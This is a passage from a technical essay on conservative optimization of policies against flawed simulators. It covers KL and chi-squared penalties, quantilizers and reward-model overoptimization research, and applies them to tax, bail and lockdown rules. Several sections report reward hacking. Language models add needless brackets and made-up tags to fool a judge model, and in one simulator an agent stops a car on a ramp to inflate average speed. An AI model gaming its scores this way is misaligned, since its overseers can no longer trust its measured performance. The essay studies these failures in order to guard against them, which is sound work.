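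They keep the formula for the safe step as a guide, but replace the factor of 1/4 with a number chosen by experiment. In their tests on pole balancing, averaged over 50 runs, a constant mixing weight made learning more stable but required many more samples. Their analysis for exact estimates shows why. Each round is guaranteed to reduce the remaining gap to the best policy to at most $1 - \alpha(1-\gamma)$ times its previous size. At a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$, a full switch ($\alpha = 1$) is guaranteed to halve the gap in 7 rounds, while a weight of $\alpha = 0.005$ takes 1,386. When the estimates are exact, there are no errors for smaller steps to guard against, so the delay has no benefit.

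Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, try to recover the guarantee. They observe that the original theory needs accurate values for essentially every situation and action, which neural networks and other approximations do not provide. Their method computes a value estimate that provably never exceeds the true value, and raises this estimate as far as it can in each round. A version called CRPI chooses the mixing weight from a bound that includes the approximation error. The policy's real performance can still dip between rounds, but it never drops below the estimate, which itself never decreases.

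The experiments suggest that cautious estimates may matter more than cautious steps. RPI, a version of the new method, uses the floor but switches fully to the new policy each round. In a stock-control problem, it found better policies on average than ordinary conservative policy iteration, even though the latter often estimated values very accurately. RPI also had the highest average in a problem with sparse rewards, where conservative policy iteration did poorly because it learned slowly. CRPI was competitive in both. These problems were small, with 50 situations each, and the methods were given the exact rules of the environment. In a faulty simulator, the floor would apply to the simulated value, which could be well above the real one.

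### What a moving anchor guarantees

The same limitation applies to every guarantee in this family. The proofs compare a policy's value before and after a step in the environment that supplies the samples. That is the environment that matters for a robot learning by trial and error in the physical world. A tax designer's samples come from a simulator, however, so the proofs guarantee higher simulated welfare $S$ but not higher real welfare $W$. In the earlier example with a 37% top rate, each five-point step toward 85% raises simulated revenue, but steps beyond about 50% lower real revenue.

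Schulman and colleagues draw this distinction when they discuss a 2014 method by Levine and Abbeel, which also limits KL divergence, but does so to keep the policy where an estimated model of the environment is valid. TRPO builds no such model. It limits divergence because the situations the old policy encounters may be a poor guide to those the new policy will encounter. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (2023) claims to guarantee steady improvement without limiting the divergence between successive policies. If that is right, a designer could guarantee improvement in the sampled environment without keeping the new policy close to the old one.

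These methods also use a moving anchor. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2020) describes TRPO's region as lying around "the most recent iterate", meaning the latest policy. The proof gives a chain of comparisons,

$$V(\pi_0) \le V(\pi_1) \le V(\pi_2) \le \dots$$

in which every link concerns neighbours, and nothing in the chain limits the distance from $\pi_0$. Even the tiny step of 0.005 adds up. After 139 such steps, the original rule makes fewer than half of the decisions.

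A divergence penalty with a moving anchor weakens in a precise way. Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, analyse a program that maximizes its estimated score $q$ minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the previous policy. With exact optimization, each round multiplies the previous probabilities by $\exp(q/\lambda)$. If the estimates stay the same from round to round, then after $k$ rounds

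$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{k\,q(a)/\lambda} \ \text{ (moving anchor)}, \qquad \pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{q(a)/\lambda} \ \text{ (fixed anchor)}.$$

So a moving penalty of strength $\lambda$ has the same effect after $k$ rounds as a fixed one of strength $\lambda/k$. Suppose the existing policy chooses option B in 1% of cases, and the simulator wrongly scores B one point above the alternative. With $\lambda = 1$, the share of cases that get option B changes as follows:

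| Rounds | Moving anchor | Fixed anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 2.7% |

The fixed column is what a penalty toward a reference policy would give.

The weakening penalty is an advantage in the problem that Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues study. The policy after many rounds depends on the average of all the estimates so far, so random errors in separate rounds tend to cancel. Their bound on the final loss depends on the size of the average error, while the bound for the usual method without a penalty adds up the sizes of the separate errors. But a simulator that leaves out emigration has the same error in every round, so averaging does not remove it, and after a thousand rounds the penalty that might have contained it is a thousand times weaker.

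### The simulation lemma

To say anything about real welfare, a designer needs a bound on the gap between $S$ and $W$. The standard one is the *simulation lemma*. It follows in a few lines from an identity that Eshwar and colleagues use in their proofs, with the simulated value in place of their estimate. Suppose the simulator has the rewards right but is sometimes wrong about which situation comes next. Let $e(\pi)$ be its average error per step in *total variation*, which is the share of probability that it puts on the wrong next situations. With unscaled values,

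$$|S(\pi) - W(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; e(\pi)\; \frac{R}{1-\gamma}.$$

With an error of 0.01, a discount of 0.9 and a reward of at most 1, the possible gap is 0.9 × 0.01 × 10/0.1 = 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 10. At worst, each misplaced percent of probability replaces a future worth 10 with one worth 0, which lowers the expected value by 0.1 per step. These losses start one step later and, discounted over the whole run, add up to 0.9. That is 18 times the gain of 0.05 that Kakade and Langford's formula guaranteed on the same scale. An error common to the old and new policies would cancel in the comparison, but the lemma gives no estimate of how much of the error they share.

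The error $e(\pi)$ is averaged over the situations and actions that occur when the *candidate* policy $\pi$ operates in the real world. The modellers only have records from the existing policy $\pi_0$, so they can measure $e(\pi_0)$ but not $e(\pi)$. The candidate's error can be far larger than $e(\pi_0)$ if the optimizer has found one of the rare flaws that Dann, Mansour and Mohri warn about.

Staying close to the existing policy limits how much larger that error can be. Suppose the candidate changes at most a share $\alpha$ of decisions in any situation. Then at most a share $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ of the discounted run consists of changed decisions and whatever follows them. The rest looks the same as under the existing policy, and therefore

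$$e(\pi) \le e(\pi_0) + \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}.$$

For a simulator with a 1% error under the existing policy, and the same discount and rewards, this gives:

| Decisions changed from the existing policy | Largest possible average error | Largest possible gap between $S$ and $W$ (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 1.8 |
| 0.5% | 6% | 5.4 |
| 1% | 11% | 9.9 |

The shares in the left-hand column are measured from the policy that generated the data, so the anchor has to stay fixed at that policy. A moving anchor would let the search take two steps of 0.5% each, and the bound would then allow an error almost as large as the whole scale. The table assumes the worst case, in which the simulator is completely wrong after any change. A simulator that captures some stable facts about how people behave will do much better, but the existing policy's records can't show how much.

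Counting changed decisions works for rules that choose among a few options, such as detaining or releasing a defendant, but it works poorly for tax rates. A rate of 38% differs from one of 37% in every case, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the bound is useless, although a simulator fitted to rates between 30% and 45% is probably accurate at both. For taxes, the argument for staying close to the existing policy depends on a further assumption, that the simulator's error grows gradually with the change in the rate. The lemma also requires the real odds of moving from one situation to the next to be the same under every rule. If people change their plans when the government announces a new rule, as Lucas warned, those odds change too, and the error measured under the existing policy may understate the error under the new one, even in situations that the records cover well.

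## Penalties on divergence from a reference policy

Under the simulation lemma, closeness protects real welfare only if the anchor stays at the policy that generated the data. The most common way to keep an optimizer near a fixed anchor is to penalize its KL divergence from that anchor, called the *reference policy* in machine-learning papers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this penalty to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Researchers began using it on language models in 2019, and most of the evidence about how well it works comes from those models.

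### How the penalty changes the odds

Suppose a designer chooses among several options and is allowed to choose at random. Option $i$ has probability $q_i$ under the reference and a simulated score $s_i$. The designer looks for new probabilities $p_i$ that maximize

$$\sum_i p_i s_i \;-\; \beta \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The first sum is the expected score, the second is the KL divergence from the reference, and $\beta$ is the price per unit of divergence. At the best choice, moving a little probability from one option to another cannot raise the total. The quantity $s_i - \beta\log(p_i/q_i) - \beta$ must therefore be the same for every option, and solving for $p_i$ gives

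$$p_i = \frac{q_i\, e^{s_i/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j q_j\, e^{s_j/\beta}.$$

The solution multiplies each option's reference probability by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, then divides by $Z$ so the probabilities add up to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes this as tilting the reference toward high scores, and notes that an option with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, however high its score.

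Take an invented case with three options, where the reference strongly favours the current rule:

| Option | Reference probability | Simulated gain | Share at β = 2 | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 90% | 0 | 76.9% | 34.2% | 0.4% |
| Small reform | 9% | 1 | 12.7% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| Radical reform | 1% | 5 | 10.4% | 56.5% | 99.3% |

Suppose the radical reform's gain of 5 is a simulator error and the reform would really lose 1. At $\beta = 1$, the error raises the reform's share from 0.3% to more than half. In general, overstating an option by $E$ multiplies its odds against any correctly scored option by $e^{E/\beta}$, which is about 400 here.

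A low probability under the reference policy gives little protection against simulation error, because a rule's weight grows exponentially with its simulated gain. The current rule starts out 90 times as likely as the radical reform, yet a simulated gain of $4.5\beta$ makes them equally likely. If the radical reform were ten times rarer, it would need only $2.3\beta$ more. Doubling $\beta$ doubles the error that the penalty can withstand, but real gains must then also be twice as large to have the same effect. At $\beta = 2$, the probability of the small reform, which the simulator scored correctly, rises only from 9% to 13%.

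### A statute has no probabilities

Language models sample their words at random, so two versions of a model usually overlap in what they might write. A tax statute is one fixed schedule, so as a distribution it puts probability 1 on that schedule and 0 on all others. The KL divergence of a 38% rate from a 37% rate then contains the logarithm of 1/0 and is infinite, as is the divergence of an 85% rate. With any positive $\beta$, the penalty is therefore the same for small and large changes, and it rules out all of them.

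The three-option example avoided this because its reference gave both reforms some probability, but those probabilities were invented, and a real statute does not supply them. The example's answer is also a lottery, and a government that dislikes lotteries might enact the most likely option instead. It would then keep the current rule if $\beta$ is above 1.11 and adopt the radical reform if $\beta$ is below 1.11. The small reform is never the most likely option, so the penalty loses its moderating effect when the government chooses a single law this way.

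The simplest substitute is the distance between the numbers in the two schedules. This is closely related to KL. If we imagine that both top rates carry bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, the divergence of a rate $t$ from the existing 37% is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{(t-37)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The penalty of 0.08 times the squared distance in the earlier top-rate example is therefore a KL penalty with $\sigma = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, or equivalently with $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.16$. The mathematics does not determine the noise level $\sigma$, so the modeller still has to decide how many points count as far from the reference policy, and how to weigh a point on one bracket against a point on another.

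A government could also actually randomize the rule, for instance by drawing lots for which districts try a reform. With the probabilities in the column for $\beta = 2$, about a tenth of districts would get the radical reform, which would also produce real data on it. This is hard to defend for an income tax, since two people with the same income would owe different amounts because of a draw. The reference policy also needs some variation, because the divergence is still infinite if every district had the same law before.

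Bail decisions already vary in this way because judges disagree, so a fixed rule can have a finite divergence from past practice. If judges released 80% of defendants with a certain record, a rule that releases all of them has a divergence of $\log(1/0.8) = 0.22$ in those cases. If judges released only 5%, the divergence is 3.0.

For taxes, the remaining option is to compare the outcomes of the two rules. Two fixed schedules produce overlapping distributions of income, hours worked and residence. If 1% of top earners emigrate each year under the existing schedule and 3% would under the new one, the KL divergence in that outcome is 0.013. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) penalizes a distance of this kind, using chi-squared divergence instead of KL. But the 3% has to come from the simulator, as in the top-rate example.

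### Over-optimization in language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to raise its score from the reward model, usually with a KL penalty for diverging from the version it started from. The reward model serves as the simulator here, and because it learned from the old model's answers, it becomes less reliable as the new model's answers move away from them.

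Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a model can be optimized against a reward model's score before that score becomes misleading. Human grading at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized GPT-3-style models against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

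They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

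The coefficient $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

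Gao and colleagues also tested whether the penalty works better than stopping training early, and in their runs it did not. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so a model trained with no penalty and stopped at the same distance did equally well. The penalty did raise the *proxy* score at a given distance, but not the gold score, so the gap between the two scores widened. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and that PPO already limits each update.

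Stopping early requires knowing when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see when the gold model's score peaked, but a tax designer has nothing like that model. Whichever method the designer uses, somebody must choose in advance how far the new policy may move from the existing one.

Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model $k$ times on fresh data during optimization would raise the reinforcement-learning curve by $b\,d\log k$. They assumed that the coefficients stay the same in each round and that distances add across rounds, and they did not run the experiment.

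These were models of the GPT-3 generation, and the particular coefficients are now of historical interest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train on human comparisons without a separate reward model also over-optimize. The curve has the same shape, and the reinforcement-learning formula fits it well.

### Errors with heavy tails

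The proxies in these experiments became misleading gradually. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study scores that are occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{tx}\Pr(X > x)$ goes to infinity for every $t > 0$. They prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected score and, at the same time, arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

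The policy does this by picking huge errors very rarely. Suppose that under the reference the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for $x$ above 1. A new policy matches the reference except that it raises the chance of an error above a threshold $T$ to $5/T$. The table gives the new policy's divergence from the reference and, for comparison, what the divergence would be if the chance of exceeding $x$ under the reference were $e^{-x}$, which is not heavy-tailed.

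| Threshold $T$ | New chance of an error above $T$ | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.072 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.00014 | 5.0 |

In every row, the expected score rises by about 7.5 with the heavy tail and 5 with the exponential one. This gain is the probability of the error times its size, so $T$ cancels. The divergence is roughly the same probability times the logarithm of how rare the error was under the reference policy. With the exponential tail, that logarithm grows as fast as $T$, so the divergence stays near 5, but with the heavy tail it grows only like $\log T$, so the divergence approaches zero as $T$ grows.

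No $\beta$ is large enough to stop this, because the score minus the penalty has no upper limit. In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference 99.9995% of the time, so its true value can be about the same as before while its score looks excellent. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that the optimization produces no real improvement. Welfare need not collapse, although it could if the rare options were also very harmful.

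Their result is more hopeful when the error $X$ is light-tailed and independent of the true value $V$. The true value then keeps rising as the penalty weakens, without limit if $V$ is unbounded. The exponential formula makes this plausible. The score is $V + X$, and $e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. Because $X$ is independent of $V$, the second factor doesn't affect how strongly the policy favours high $V$.

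But a policy simulator's errors are unlikely to be independent of true value, because they tend to be larger for rules far from the data. Kwa and colleagues show that even a small departure from independence can overturn the result. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but it varies widely among middling options and is absent among the best and worst. Selecting for ever higher scores then yields middling options with large positive errors.

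Kwa and colleagues tested how heavy the tails are in two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for texts that one of the models scores too highly. If a language model produced the best text they found 1% of the time, its expected score would rise by only about 0.02, while its divergence would exceed 13. This is reassuring about those two models, though a stronger search might find texts that exploit them more. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why human-feedback training has worked.

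Clipping the score to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but it backfires where the real stakes are also heavy-tailed. In stock trading, for example, a program with clipped rewards is penalized no more for a huge loss than for one at the limit of the range. A pandemic-planning program would have the same problem, since much of its purpose is to prevent rare, enormous death tolls.

### Keeping, resetting or dropping the penalty

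Developers have since split over the penalty. According to Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as mathematics with a known answer, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Their own experiments suggest that the choice should depend on how easily the model can fool the score. They trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, scoring the answers either by a fixed rule or by another language model acting as judge. These are the shares of test problems the models then got right:

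| Training | Fixed rule, 0.5B model | Fixed rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the fixed rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge and no penalty, the larger model ended up far worse than before training. Ackermann and colleagues saw models add unnecessary brackets and made-up tags to fool the judge, even though the judge was given the correct answer. A policy simulator is more like the judge than the fixed rule, because its score is an estimate that can be badly wrong.

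*Gradient regularization*, which did best in all four columns, does not use a reference policy. It favours policies whose score barely changes when the program's parameters change a little, on the theory that falsely high scores tend to be narrow peaks. I would not expect it to work in the earlier tax example, where simulated revenue has a broad, smooth hump around 85% that is entirely wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method can favour flat but incorrect maxima, though they did not encounter any.

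Other developers keep the penalty but update the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) finds that the KL term gradually dominates training and stalls it, so its method periodically resets the reference to a recent version of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same while training a model to give shorter answers, because a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

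In theory, such resets only weaken the penalty, as in the analysis by Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues. Ackermann and colleagues derive the same result, but when they tested resetting on a summarization task with a gold reward model like Gao's, it raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 62% to 78%, and no fixed $\beta$ matched it. They think the long training between resets moves the model toward flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate.

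This is evidence that a moving anchor does not always do worse. But the benefit vanished for one of the four models on that task, and on a broader set of instructions, resetting did worse than the fixed penalty at two of three model sizes. If the explanation is right, the benefit also depends on errors being narrow peaks.

The penalty can also preserve the reference policy's faults. In one test in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had been making a model cheat less than it did originally, but a stronger KL penalty cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Similarly, if an existing public policy is bad, keeping new rules close to it keeps the harm in place.

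Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain why adjusting the penalty cannot guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. They study an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Two worlds can produce identical training records even though the accepted answers that are correct in one are wrong in the other, and vice versa. A correction that reduces errors in the first world then reduces correct answers in the second. So no method that uses only the training record can offer that guarantee, and a penalty on distance uses even less information. They propose auditing some of the accepted answers and using the results to correct the training. A policy designer's nearest equivalent would be a trial of the proposed rule on real people.

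### Quantilizers

With a KL penalty, a high enough score can push the probability of any option the reference allows close to 1. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, published in 2016, limits each option's probability directly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where she worked, describes the method as ranking the options by score, keeping the best fraction $q$ of the reference distribution, and drawing at random from that fraction.

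In the three-option example with $q = 0.1$, the best tenth consists of the radical reform (1%) and the small reform (9%), so the quantilizer picks the radical reform 10% of the time and the small one 90%. With $q = 0.5$, the shares are 2% and 18%, and the current rule gets the other 80%. The radical reform's share never exceeds $0.01/q$, whether its simulated gain is 5 or 5,000. Under the KL penalty with $\beta = 1$, a simulated gain of 10 would give it a 99.5% share.

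The safety guarantee follows in one line. A quantilizer picks option $a$ with probability $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$, where $D(a)$ is its probability under the reference. If each option does some harm $h(a) \ge 0$, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a).$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the reference policy, so at most ten times for $q = 0.1$. This bound holds even if nobody knows which options are harmful. Taylor also proved that, among all methods with this guarantee, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score.

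The bound is useful only if average harm under the reference is small. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, assumes that the score never understates an option's true value and that, under the reference, it overstates that value by at most $k$ on average. The quantilizer's true value is then at least its expected score minus $k/q$. In the example, the expected score at $q = 0.1$ is 1.4, so a real gain is guaranteed only if $k$ is below 0.14. If the radical reform is the only option the simulator overstates, this requires an overstatement of less than 14. With a larger overstatement, the quantilizer loses on average, even though it picks the reform only one time in ten.

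Past records may not be enough to tell whether $k$ is small. An option with a 1% chance under the reference may never have been chosen, so nobody has seen the harm it does. The guarantee also assumes that the score never understates. Carey shows that a weaker guarantee still holds if the understatement is limited. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, copying the reference is the only strategy with a guarantee.

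Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, each with a misleading score. In all three, the quantilizers did better by the true measure than a program that maximized the score. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping-robot game, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, which was not the game where quantilizers did best.

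A theorem by Kwa and colleagues suggests that the gains may be limited. They analyse a policy that samples from the reference but keeps only options that score above a threshold, which is essentially a quantilizer. If errors in the score are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, the average true value falls back to the reference's level as the threshold rises. The quantilizer's bound on harm still holds, but the selection brings no benefit.

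MIRI reports that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. One likely reason is that the bound applies to each draw separately. If a government with $q = 0.1$ draws a new rule every year, a particular sequence of three rules can become a thousand times as likely as under the reference. Harm from the sequence, like the back-to-back surcharges in the earlier example, can grow by the same factor.

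*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would set $q$. It warns that lowering $q$ will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. For public rules, finding a trusted distribution is harder than setting $q$. A quantilizer whose reference is a single existing statute always returns that statute. A usable reference would have to be a distribution over laws, perhaps those that similar countries have enacted, with some reason to believe that a typical one does little harm.

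Even then, the government would have to pick an option at random for the guarantee to hold. Carey notes that when the options form a continuum, as tax rates nearly do, each option has probability zero under the reference, so a method that always picks one of them has no guarantee. That includes methods that choose the option with the best weighted sum of score and closeness to past behaviour, which is how most people would build a cautious tax designer.

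## Lockdown and traffic control regularized toward a base policy

Most of the evidence on divergence penalties comes from chatbots, which give one answer and stop. A public rule stays in force for years and changes the situations it will later have to handle. In the closest experiments to that setting, Laidlaw and colleagues trained programs to set lockdowns, steer cars and dose insulin in simulators. Each program optimized a flawed score, with a penalty for moving away from a *base policy* representing ordinary behaviour. The penalties prevented disaster in all three simulators. The programs achieved most of the possible improvement in two of them and about a fifth in the lockdown simulator, but only at penalty strengths that a real government would have had no way to identify.

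### Three simulators with a flawed score

Each simulator has two scores. The program optimizes the *proxy reward*, and the experimenters use the *true reward* only to grade the result.

| Simulator | What the program controls | True reward | Proxy reward | What the base policy imitates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | Strictness of restrictions, given test results | Infections, restrictions and political cost | The same without political cost | Government strategies, some real and some written by hand |
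| Traffic | A few cars among human drivers where a ramp joins a highway | Short average commute | High average speed | A standard formula for how people drive |
| Insulin | Doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes | A standard measure of health risk | Low spending on insulin | A feedback controller tuned by the designers of an earlier simulator |

The traffic program finds an exploit in which one of its cars stops on the ramp and never moves again. Highway traffic no longer has to slow down for merging cars, so average speed rises, while everyone behind the stopped car remains stuck.

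In the lockdown simulator, the program's score leaves out political cost. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), which reuses the simulator, lists the score's weights as 10 for infections, 0.1 for low restrictions and 0.01 for smooth changes. The true reward adds political cost with a weight of 10, the same as infections.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the lockdown base policy on a mixture of strategies that governments used during the pandemic and strategies that researchers wrote by hand. It is therefore not the existing policy of any particular country, and the data on its outcomes come from the simulator rather than from real public health records.

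Laidlaw and colleagues also chose training settings in which a program without a penalty would exploit its score. Their experiments therefore test how well a penalty prevents this failure, but not how common such failures are.

### When a proxy is good enough to optimize

Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic as long as people drive normally, because on ordinary days faster traffic means shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a definition. Take the situations and actions that occur under the base policy, and rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. Call the rescaled proxy $\tilde Z$ and the rescaled true reward $Z$. The proxy is *r-correlated* if

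$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[\tilde Z\, Z\big] = r > 0.$$

The definition allows the two rewards to disagree completely in situations the base policy never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues call it *reward hacking* when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

A proxy learned from data meets the definition if it fits well. For instance, if its mean squared error under the base policy is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8.

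Their main theorem bounds the true gain from below. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the occupancy measure of the new policy $\pi$, meaning how often each situation and action occurs when it runs, and let $\mu_0$ be that of the base policy. With both gains in standard deviations,

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{(\mu_\pi - \mu_0)^2}{\mu_0}.$$

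The proof is short. Let $D = \tilde Z - rZ$, which is the part of the proxy that does not track the true reward. Under the base policy, $D$ has mean zero and variance $1 + r^2 - 2r^2 = 1 - r^2$. Switching to the new policy changes the average of $D$ by

$$\sum_{s,a} D\,(\mu_\pi - \mu_0) = \sum_{s,a} \big(\sqrt{\mu_0}\,D\big)\cdot\frac{\mu_\pi - \mu_0}{\sqrt{\mu_0}}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. Here the sums of squares are $1 - r^2$ and $\chi^2$. So the proxy gain minus $r$ times the true gain is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the theorem.

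Suppose the correlation is 0.8. A policy with a proxy gain of 0.45 and a divergence of 0.25 has a guaranteed true gain of (0.45 − 0.3)/0.8, or about 0.19. For a second policy with a proxy gain of 0.55 and a divergence of 1, the bound is (0.55 − 0.6)/0.8, which is negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. A designer who wanted a guarantee would have to choose the first policy, even though the second does better in the simulator.

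The same inequality also caps the proxy gain at $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. At a correlation of 0.8, a policy needs at least 60% of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance from the base policy to guarantee any improvement in the true objective. At 0.5 it needs 87%, and at 0.3 it needs 95%.

Liu and colleagues improve the bound by asking which true reward, among all those with the assumed correlation, would be worst for a given policy. Their answer is

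$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2},$$

where $g$ is the proxy gain. For the cautious policy above, this raises the guarantee from 0.19 to 0.23. But it is positive only when $g$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, which is exactly when the original bound is positive. It certifies larger gains for the same policies and doesn't certify any new ones.

Neither bound ensures that a designer will find a policy that qualifies. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for every correlation below 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive guarantee. The theorem also requires the new policy to produce only situations and actions that the base policy sometimes produces, because otherwise the divergence is infinite.

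### Why chi-squared and not KL

Both divergences grow when a new policy makes situations that were rare under the base policy more common, but chi-squared grows much faster. In a hypothetical epidemic, hospitals overflow on 1% of days under the base policy and 10% under the new one. The KL divergence is 0.14 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.82. If hospitals overflowed on only 0.01% of days under the base policy, KL would rise to just 0.60, while chi-squared would rise to about 100. The penalty uses the square root of chi-squared, so it would still rise elevenfold.

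A chi-squared penalty helps with heavy-tailed errors, where a KL penalty fails. In the earlier example, the KL divergence fell toward zero as the error size $T$ grew, but the chi-squared divergence is about $25T$, so it rises from 2,500 to 25 million over the range in that table. The theorem does not cover scores with still heavier tails, because it requires the proxy to have a finite standard deviation under the base policy.

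Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the two penalties on a small chatbot, using a large reward model in place of the true reward. The median results were close, but the worst KL run beat the starting model in only 12% of comparisons, while all five chi-squared runs beat it in 52% to 54%.

### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

For a chatbot that answers once, limiting the divergence in its answers is the same as limiting the divergence in occupancy. In the insulin simulator, the two differ. The proxy rewards saving money, so the program tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy would. Each dose is close to what the base policy might have given, so a penalty on actions is small, but the patient's glucose still drifts far outside the healthy range.

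As a simplified example of how the damage accumulates, suppose a patient starts healthy and each day has a small chance of entering a lasting bad state. The new policy doubles that chance.

| Daily chance of slipping | Discount | KL divergence in actions | Share of time healthy | Chi-squared divergence in situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 2% | 0.99 | 0.0039 | 50% → 34% | 0.11 |
| 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.999 | 0.00039 | 50% → 33% | 0.11 |

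In the second row, the program uses a longer time horizon, and a divergence in actions one-tenth as large does the same harm. The divergence in situations barely changes.

Laidlaw and colleagues use this kind of environment to prove a general version. For any penalty on actions from a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, at any strength, they construct an environment and a correlated proxy in which some policy has a higher penalized score than the base policy but a lower true reward. The proxy equals the true reward most of the time but is its exact opposite in two situations, one good and one bad. The new policy moves from the good situation to the bad one twice as often as the base policy does.

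The result rules out a guarantee that holds in every environment, but a limit on actions may still work in a particular one. In the proof, the designer fixes the penalty first, and the horizon is then made long enough that the penalty fails. The bound based on the simulation lemma also limits actions, but it avoids this problem because its limit tightens as the horizon lengthens.

### Measuring the distance with a second network

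A large simulator has far too many situations for anyone to tabulate how often each occurs. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the distance with a second network, called a *discriminator*. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the base policy and the current policy in the simulator.
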